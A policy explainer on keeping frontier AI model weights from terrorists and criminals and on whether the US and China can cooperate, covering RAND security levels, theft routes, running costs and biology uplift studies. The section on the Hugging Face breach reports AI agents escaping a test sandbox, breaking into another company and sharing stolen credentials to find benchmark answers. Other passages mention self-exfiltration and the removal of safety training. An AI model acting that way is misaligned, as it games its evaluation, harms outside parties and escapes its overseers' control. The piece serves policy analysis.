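# Keeping frontier AI model weights from terrorists and rogue actors: can the United States and China cooperate?

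## What model weights are and who might take them

The United States and China spy on each other, but both have reason to keep the most capable AI models away from terrorists, criminals and other rogue actors. It is an open question whether they can work together to do so. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would try to keep non-state actors from obtaining AI models, and by September he was proposing an AI incident alert system, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

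In the most serious case, such a group would get hold of a file containing an AI model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up the model behind a chatbot like ChatGPT or Claude. These numbers start out more or less random. The developer then runs enormous amounts of text through the model, repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly so that its predictions improve. The model's abilities, from translating French to finding security holes in software, depend on the resulting numbers. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and its weights hold most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models.

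A copy of the file is as good as the original, because the same numbers produce the same behavior on any suitable machine. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. The owner also can't undo it, because the thief can make more copies for free. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their day: a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

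### What a thief needs besides the file

RAND names only two other requirements, the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The computing power to run a model costs far less than the computing power to train one. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 750 words.

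Running a stolen model takes an expensive machine, though. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described its weights in a February 2026 risk report as "multi-terabyte". To answer at a useful speed, a model needs all of its weights in the memory of AI chips, and Nvidia's B300, a leading data-center chip, has a little under 300 gigabytes. If the weights take up two terabytes, they need at least seven such chips. In practice that means an eight-chip server, which costs several hundred thousand dollars. A thief could also rent a server, or shrink the file by rounding the numbers, which would make the model somewhat worse. A rich criminal gang could manage this. A small terrorist cell would find it harder, but it needs only one working copy, while the developer has to serve millions of customers.

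RAND's short list leaves out skilled people, so it probably understates a little what a thief would need. Somebody has to split the model across the chips and keep it running. Free software does much of this work for published models, but it may not support all the features of a secret model.

In return, the thief gets a model that nobody is monitoring. The developer can no longer read the conversations, close the account or withdraw the model. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that wants to give American labs the option of the highest level of security, pointed out in *Security* (2025) that the thief can also strip out the safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

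### Five ways a model's ability gets out

So far, the wrong people more often get to use a model's abilities through a normal account than by stealing its weights. A criminal signs up or steals someone's login, then asks the model for help while it stays on the developer's computers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers cases of this kind from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a breach tied to the criminal group ShinyHunters, AI agents did nearly all of the work of stealing more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 companies' cloud systems in about 34 hours, according to the security news site CyberScoop.

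Unauthorized use of a model can be mistaken for theft of its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had held back from general release because of its hacking ability. They had access to that model for roughly two weeks. But they never obtained the weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own document. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would have been impossible if the contractors had stolen the weights.

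Distillation copies part of a model's ability without taking its weights. Someone collects the model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in areas such as coding, hacking or biology. CyberScoop reported that the company has accused seven labs based in China of such attacks. Distillation suits an organization that already trains models and wants to catch up. It is less useful to a terrorist group, which would have to find a base model, train it and accept a weaker result than the original.

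A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Nobody then needs to steal them, and RAND saw no value in guarding particular copies of a public model.

Finally, the thief might be an AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps. An agent with access to the right systems could copy its own weights, or another model's, to a computer outside the developer's control. Anthropic lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the risks it assesses, and Thiergart argued that labs should treat their own models as a new kind of insider threat.

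Bessent's phrase about non-state actors "getting hold of" models could cover any of these. By September the official language was even looser, and Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks". The choice of meaning matters. If the phrase means theft, the two governments can ask labs to secure a file, which is a definite task. If it includes open release, they would have to restrict what their own companies publish, which is a much bigger request. Misuse of accounts is mostly for companies to police, though governments could pass on warnings. Distillation is an unlikely subject for a joint effort because one country's companies accuse the other's of it. An escaping agent might involve no human thief.

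Theft of weights is therefore the most workable reading, even though it doesn't cover most present-day misuse. Theft may also become more important. In its *August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive relative to other routes as developers check customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

How hard weights are to steal depends on who is trying. The usual terms for describing this come from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with about thirty experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The report lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help someone steal weights, in nine categories. They range from mundane methods, like cracking passwords or bribing staff, to tapping supposedly isolated networks, an armed break-in and a "military takeover". A few of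 the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND then sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level should stop attacks in the class with the same number. The table condenses the definitions, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

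| Attacker class | Who this typically is | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organizations, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | SL3 |
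| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state support | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state support | SL5 |

An OC5 operation uses people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, and infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. Even the strongest states mount only a handful of these operations. A top cyber power can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

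For cooperation against terrorists, the important line in the table is between OC3 and OC4. RAND put well-resourced terrorist organizations in OC3, in the same class as criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 but feasible for states. If that is right, SL3 should usually be enough to stop a terrorist group, even if it would not stop Chinese or American intelligence.

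The scale is less exact than it looks in the table. It grades operations rather than attackers, so a low-budget attack by a powerful state can belong in OC2. RAND says that SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart their attackers, but says only that one could plausibly claim this for SL5. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against anybody, and others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

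Higher security levels also demand much more of the lab. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights must stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in production use. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for reaching it, some of which differ significantly from current practice.

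RAND's newer study applies the same scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make training more efficient. These are harder to protect than weights because they can leak in a conversation or a few lines of code. But someone who steals a technique still has to train a model with it, so such theft mainly worries competing labs and the states behind them.

### How well the labs guard their weights now

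Outsiders cannot properly check how well companies protect their model weights, so the available figures are estimates and companies' own descriptions. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some still much lower. A later assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, which is enough to disrupt crime syndicates and insiders but not enough against states.

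In February 2026 Anthropic gave a more specific account of its own security, describing protections against "most non-state attackers", including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. For example, moving the weights requires a second employee's approval, and the network limits how fast data can leave. This limit helps because the file is so large. At 100 megabits per second, two terabytes would take about 44 hours to copy out, which leaves some time to detect the theft.

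Anthropic also said it does not claim to stop state programs that target the company specifically, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, or sophisticated insiders, meaning people who can get access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, even a senior member of the research team. So on RAND's definition Anthropic seems to fall somewhat short of SL3, although it may well meet the part that concerns outside criminals. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* adds that no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated state attackers.

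The labs do not consider this good enough. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay.

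Nearly all of this evidence comes from American companies. A joint effort would also have to protect weights in China, where the current level of security is much less clear.

### Non-state actors, proxies and rogue actors

A non-state actor is a person or group that acts for no government. Terrorist organizations and criminal gangs are the standard examples, but a lone employee who steals weights for money would count too. A proxy is a nominally private hacker or company that works for a state, or that a state knowingly tolerates. RAND's classes do not separate the two because they are based on an attacker's resources, not its loyalties. The two are also hard to separate in Anthropic's group of about ten, which the company calls non-state actors although some have a state's backing.

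"Rogue actor" is a wider term for anyone whom both rivals might want to keep away from frontier weights. Some people use it only for terrorists and criminals, while others include outcast states such as North Korea, or AI agents that have escaped human control. Calling someone a rogue is a political judgment, and Washington and Beijing do not have the same list of outcasts. Bessent's term "non-state actors" avoids part of that dispute by excluding governments, but it does not settle how to treat hackers who work both for a government ministry and for themselves.

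## The argument that rival states share this interest

When Bessent said that the two countries would keep AI models from non-state actors, he took for granted an argument that people in both countries often make in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Frontier weights in the hands of a non-state group would endanger both countries, wherever the group stole them.
2. The two governments can agree on which thieves they both want to stop.
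3. Each country gains more from the other's better security than it loses as a spy.
4. The two countries can help each other with this without exposing themselves.

If all four are true, cooperation is reasonable and the two governments could actually achieve it.

The argument depends heavily on the fact that stolen model weights can be used against targets in other countries. A gang that steals weights from a lab in Hangzhou can use them against hospitals in Ohio. The United States therefore has a stake in that lab's security, even though it can't inspect the lab or give it orders. China has the same stake in the security of labs in San Francisco.

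Even people who expect little from Beijing accept this premise. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, calls for "maximum pressure" on China through tighter export controls. But McGuire grants that a non-state actor with an AI-designed biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries, and that addressing such risks will eventually require cooperation. An attack on China alone could also do serious harm elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* compares the global effects of a cyberattack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic. The comparison is a guess, but factories all over the world depend on Chinese parts.

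### The comparison with fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most developed version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect the United States and China to compete hard over AI and to deter each other with threats of sabotage, but they describe keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors as a "shared imperative".

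Their precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons for use against each other and still worked together on the treaty, because neither wanted the bomb to spread. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, however bad relations are, because terrorists might otherwise get some of it. By the same logic, it should want China to keep track of its advanced AI chips.

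The comparison with uranium fits chips better than weights. Inspectors can count chips, as they can uranium, and a count would show if any had been stolen. States have the same motive to keep track of weights, but a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft.

Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights to be secure enough to stop terrorists, but not necessarily superpowers. That is probably around SL3 on RAND's scale. It leaves the two states some room to keep spying on each other, which makes the third premise easier to accept. But the second premise becomes harder to accept because their definition of rogue actors includes small pariah states, and Washington and Beijing disagree about which states those are.

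### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

The case for a shared interest depends on whether the Chinese government sees the same danger as Americans do, and since 2023 it has said publicly that it does. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for countries to work together against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". About two weeks later, China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which says that many AI risks are international and "so are best addressed through international cooperation", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes.

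An American official could endorse the ministry's list of culprits, but the two governments don't always agree on who belongs on it. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that China blames for terrorist attacks, from one of its terrorism lists, and Beijing objected. In the same document, the ministry also demanded equal rights for all countries to develop AI and opposed "technological monopolies", a complaint that fits American export controls.

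Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, with help from research labs, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework warns that models pick up knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their training data, and that extremists or terrorists could use this knowledge to design, make and use such weapons. This would raise security risks "across all regions", in the English wording that China Daily quoted. One remedy the framework proposes is to leave sensitive weapons data out of training.

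The framework is better evidence of what Chinese experts believe than a speech at the United Nations would be. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, so its drafters had less reason to write what foreigners like to hear. But it is not binding, and it covers nearly thirty risks. Sheehan and Singer add that the main motive for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, and they don't expect that to change.

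Several Chinese scholars raised the same threat around the Beijing summit in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University mentioned non-state actors gaining the ability to carry out cyber and biological attacks, and Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, listed terrorist misuse among the cross-border risks that the two countries should assess together. Neither speaks for the government, and the official Chinese announcement of the new AI dialogue did not specify its scope, so only Bessent tied the talks to non-state actors.

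McGuire doubts that Beijing cares much about this threat compared with falling further behind the United States. At the only previous official dialogue, in 2024, the American side sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) concludes that the two sides are not really negotiating about the same problem. That may be true of the talks, but it doesn't refute the first premise, because a government can fear terrorists with AI and fear falling behind even more. Which fear is greater does affect how much Beijing would give up for better security.

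### Why each state buys too little security

Even if both governments fear a leak, each may guard its own labs too lightly when acting alone, because it weighs only its own losses. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, contrasts a self-driving car that malfunctions in Shenzhen or San Francisco, where the damage is local, with a model that makes it easy to design a biological weapon. Such a model endangers everyone, including people in countries that had no say in how its developer handled it. Economists call harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it a negative externality.

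To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a security measure at American labs would cost the United States 10 in money and slower research. By making theft less likely, it would spare each country an expected loss of 6. The United States won't accept a cost of 10 to save 6, even though the two countries together would save 12. China faces the same choice about its own labs. The table gives each country's net result, with the United States first.

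| | China buys the measure | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States buys the measure** | +2, +2 | −4, +6 |
| **United States does not** | +6, −4 | 0, 0 |

If both countries buy, each pays 10 and saves 12, for a net gain of 2. But whatever China does, the United States comes out 4 better by not buying, and the same is true for China. So neither buys, and both end up with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each make the best choice for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Promises alone would not solve it, because each country would do best by promising to buy and then not buying, and a lab's internal security is hard to observe from abroad.

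A similar gap exists inside each country. A lab that loses its weights loses some business and reputation, while the victims of an attack bear most of the harm. Each government can deal with that by regulating its own labs, but it can't regulate the other country's labs.

### Is action at home enough?

The result depends on the example's numbers. If the measure spared each country 15, each would buy it for its own sake and they would have nothing to negotiate. The United States and China are so large that each would bear a big share of any worldwide catastrophe, so many cheap measures are probably worth buying for either country alone. That is a good reason to think each government could simply act at home.

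Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, comes closest to this view with an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel". He thinks that binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now, and that each government will make the most important decisions domestically, out of self-interest, whatever the other does.

Both countries are already moving to restrict access to some AI models. China is moving toward requiring its most capable models to stay closed, with access only for approved users, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reported in July, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, that the US government had restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users. Both governments seem to have acted at least partly out of fear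 that the other would use the models to attack its networks, but keeping weights closed also makes them harder for a terrorist group to get.

This objection is to the third premise of the case for cooperation. Better security in China may benefit the United States a great deal, but that is a reason to cooperate only if China wouldn't have improved its security anyway.

Sheehan wants the two countries to exchange information about emerging threats and about ways to test for and reduce dangerous capabilities, because an AI catastrophe could cross borders. He accepts that parallel action may not be enough. He argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

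In the example, such advice might cut the cost of the measure from 10 to 5. Each country would then adopt it alone, to save 6, without having to trust the other to keep a promise. Sharing advice is still cooperation, but it requires no bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander favor the same format and reject any trading of concessions. This form of the argument seems the most promising, although it wouldn't be enough for measures that stay expensive even with advice, such as restrictions that seriously slow a lab's research. The dilemma in the table remains for those measures.

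### Who gains from a common enemy

Chinese critics often suspect that American talk of shared dangers serves to lock in the American lead. They can cite Bessent, who said in the same interview in which he announced the protocol on non-state actors that it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

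Chinese suspicion of arms control predates AI. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development globally would require cooperation with China, and that the United States should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that China's state-run Global Times called this a "Cold War playbook". In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, even Xiao, who favors narrow cooperation, thinks that slowing competitors is becoming as important to Washington as staying ahead.

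This objection also applies to the third premise, which counts only what a state loses in its ability to spy. Falling behind a rival because of an agreement is also a loss, and a state might refuse such an agreement even if it reduced the danger from terrorists. The second premise is also doubtful if the stronger country decides who counts as a rogue actor. AI Safety in China reported that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity a condition of cooperation and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

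American skeptics suspect the opposite, that China uses safety talks to catch up. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, said that Beijing used earlier meetings primarily "to gather information about the United States", according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*. If she is right, the fourth premise is doubtful, because the side that offers help also gives away information.

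The lock-in objection is stronger against some US requests than others. Limits on open-weight models would hurt China badly, since nearly all of its models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure for such limits as a backdoor restraint on its competitiveness. Chip tracking could look similar. But a Chinese lab that guards its unpublished weights against criminals keeps its model and can still sell access to it. The objection therefore seems fairly weak against a narrow request to guard those weights, except that each side values being able to spy on the other.

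Suspicion could still cause the talks to fail. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked thirteen people to rate the feasibility and value of twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. Risks from non-state actors were among the best topics on the two scores combined. The six participants in Track II dialogues, which are talks between experts who don't formally represent their governments, were optimistic about nearly every topic. The other seven, former US officials who had sat in government talks with China, gave only nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix open-source software a better than even chance of a productive dialogue.

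## What terrorists, criminals and runaway AI agents could do with stolen weights

The first premise of the case for cooperation is that a non-state group with frontier weights would endanger both countries. A particular group poses this danger only if it can get the weights, run them, and then do harm that it could not have done without them.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of early December 2026, no outside hackers are publicly confirmed to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The two leaks that RAND counted both started with people who had legitimate access. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its early customers. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its models, but did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private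 individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The most prominent public accusations of copying are about distillation. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). The dispute is serious, but it concerns established companies allegedly querying models rather than criminals stealing weights.

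The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that weights are safe. A lab may not notice that someone has copied its weights, or may notice and keep quiet. However, a criminal gang would probably want to sell the weights, and advertising them would make the theft hard to hide.

### The skills of criminals and terrorists

Some criminal groups are good enough at hacking to be a plausible threat. In 2022 Lapsus$, a loose gang that included British teenagers, stole source code from Microsoft and Samsung, largely by getting into employees' accounts, even though both companies had large security teams. But source code is easier to take unnoticed than model weights, because it is much smaller than a file of several terabytes. The best gangs probably belong in OC3, the class that the leading labs say they can mostly stop, so a theft by one of them would be difficult but plausible.

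Terrorist groups have a much weaker record. RAND also puts "well-resourced terrorist organizations" in OC3, but this seems to describe what such a group could pay for rather than what any group has done. Hackers who supported the Islamic State mostly defaced websites and published lists of names and addresses. In one of the more serious cases, a hacker from Kosovo stole personal data on about 1,300 American soldiers and officials from a company's server in 2015 and passed it to the Islamic State. That attack was closer to OC1 or OC2. No terrorist organization is known to have broken into anything as well defended as a frontier lab.

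### AI as a source of hacking skill

RAND classifies attackers partly by how many skilled people they have. If AI can replace some of those people, a small group could move up a class without hiring anyone.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found and exploited zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Some skeptics thought the company was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months later and reached a mixed verdict.

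Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a system and writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner doesn't want. To measure exploit writing, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

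The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 notable organizations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so some of the increase may come from more searching rather than a more capable model. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms.

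An attacker breaking into a lab needs more than one exploit, because it has to move from machine to machine until it reaches the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do this on simulated networks, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement over earlier models. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems, as a frontier lab's should be.

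AI therefore probably makes OC3 groups more dangerous, but it does not turn them into OC4 groups. State-backed attackers also have legal protection, infrastructure and time, which a model can't supply. Defenders also get the strongest models first, at least when developers hold them back as Anthropic did.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company without any person or state telling them to. OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model for internal use, on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI ran them with "reduced cyber refusals" and without the filters it uses for customers, so that it could measure their full abilities (OpenAI, 2026).

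The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Some may have been impossible. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages to the sandbox, and used it to get onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. They broke in using more flaws and login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They also shared discoveries and stolen credentials with each other on an improvised message board.

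According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's live dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

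The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Neither company has reported that the agents took any model weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because the agents were looking for test answers, and the public accounts do not establish whether they could have reached weights if they had tried.

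OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 about earlier activity by agents in the same test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents were inside Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. OpenAI did not link the breach to its own models until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

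Once OpenAI knew, it could shut down the research model and lock the model's weights in restricted storage. This worked because OpenAI had every copy. If an agent had sent the weights to a computer elsewhere, switching off OpenAI's copies would not have stopped it.

The breach is also the best public evidence of what a group of AI agents can do to a real company. A gang with the same models could do somewhat less, because these agents ran on OpenAI's computing power for free. Still, OpenAI expects attackers to copy the approach, and calls more sophisticated attacks of this kind a "credible near-term threat".

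### What it costs to run a stolen model

Renting the eight-chip server that a two-terabyte model needs costs much less upfront than buying one. Cloud companies' prices vary a lot. At $5 per chip per hour, a fairly low assumption, the server costs $40 an hour, or about $29,000 a month. At $15 per chip per hour, it costs about $88,000 a month. If the weights take up four terabytes, the thief needs two servers and the total cost doubles.

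The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or one every 12 seconds. If each action required the model to write 2,000 tokens, it would have to write about 160 tokens per second, which one eight-chip server could probably manage. At $40 an hour, the server would cost $2,400 for two and a half days.

The real cost of such an attack would be higher, perhaps much higher. OpenAI said its models used substantial computing power just to get out of the sandbox, and it was running many agents at once, most of which contributed nothing to the breach. But even a hundred times as much would be $240,000, which is within the $1 million that RAND assumes an OC3 group can spend on one operation. A lone amateur couldn't afford to run a stolen frontier model for long, but a successful ransomware gang could.

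The thief also needs someone who can set the model up. Hugging Face's response shows that a competent team can do this quickly. When the company tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the company then switched to its own copy of GLM-5.2, a model that anyone may download. But Hugging Face employs specialists in this kind of work, and a secret model would probably be harder to set up.

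A thief who ran stolen weights on a rented cloud server would be fairly hard to detect. A cloud company knows who is paying and how much data goes in and out, but it doesn't normally examine what customers keep in memory, and a single eight-chip server is an ordinary order. Someone training a new frontier model would need many thousands of chips and would be much easier to spot. A cloud company could search its customers' files for known stolen weights, but it would need the developer's help and much more access than most customers would accept. Renting does leave a payment record, though this might be more useful to police investigating an attack than to anyone trying to prevent one.

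### A model without its safeguards

A criminal can already use a frontier model through an ordinary account, so stolen weights matter only if they allow something the account doesn't. The main difference is the safeguards. A thief escapes the developer's monitoring, the separate filters that check requests and answers, and the standing instructions that developers give the model.

These outer layers can make a big difference. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often its models would attack off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. Adding the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. The test measured models misbehaving on their own rather than helping criminals, but in both cases the protection is outside the weights.

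The model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but a thief can weaken it with more training, which costs far less than building the model did. Labs also make less restricted versions for testing, as OpenAI did, and a thief might steal one of those. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for the general public and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for approved users. Anyone who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would probably get something close to Mythos 5.

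### Can AI help novices make biological weapons?

Fears about terrorists center on biology because a disease could spread to every country. The best test so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory found no clear effect on its main measure.

Active Site, a research organization, ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, so the trial is a fair approximation of access to unguarded weights. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the group with AI, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet-only group,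 according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Chance could easily produce such a difference (P = 0.759).

The other results, though, slightly favor the group with AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that this group did better on 16 of 17 steps, although the trend was not statistically significant. A further analysis found an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get through more of the intermediate steps. So the models probably helped a bit. Only about nine people finished in total, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion.

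Novices get much more out of AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI did significantly better, and in some cases they also did better than experts.

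The two studies are consistent if beginners struggle mainly with handling the materials rather than with knowing what to do. A researcher who worked on the laboratory trial noted in a post for METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, that before the trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Even so, AI help did not make beginners competent virologists in eight weeks.

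Neither study shows what a terrorist group could do with a frontier model now. The laboratory trial tested novices using models that are now more than a year old, and a serious group would not rely on novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. The cult then killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Expert advice on what was going wrong might have helped such a group more than it would help a beginner, but the trial did not test this.

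It's also unclear how much danger theft would add. The participants in Zhang and colleagues' study got help from the models despite their safeguards. If a terrorist can get most of that help through an account, stealing the weights adds little danger. That could change as developers check their customers more strictly, which is one reason Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive.

### Which groups fit the premise

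Criminal gangs fit the first premise best. A few might be able to steal weights, many could afford to run them, and AI's help is easiest to see in hacking. Gangs threaten both countries. In 2023 the ransomware gang LockBit attacked the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted trading in US government bonds. But stolen weights would probably lead to more and worse cybercrime, which both governments have lived with for decades, and gangs already get a lot of help from AI through ordinary accounts. A gang with the best model and no filters could do much more damage than today's gangs, though any estimate of how much more would be a guess.

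Terrorists could do much more harm than criminals, but they are much less able to do it. No known terrorist group seems able to steal frontier weights by itself, and the evidence that a model would enable one to build a working biological weapon is weak. But a gang or an insider could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, and a terrorist group would then need only a rented server and someone to run the model. The two governments therefore have to secure labs against criminals too if they want to protect themselves from terrorists with AI.

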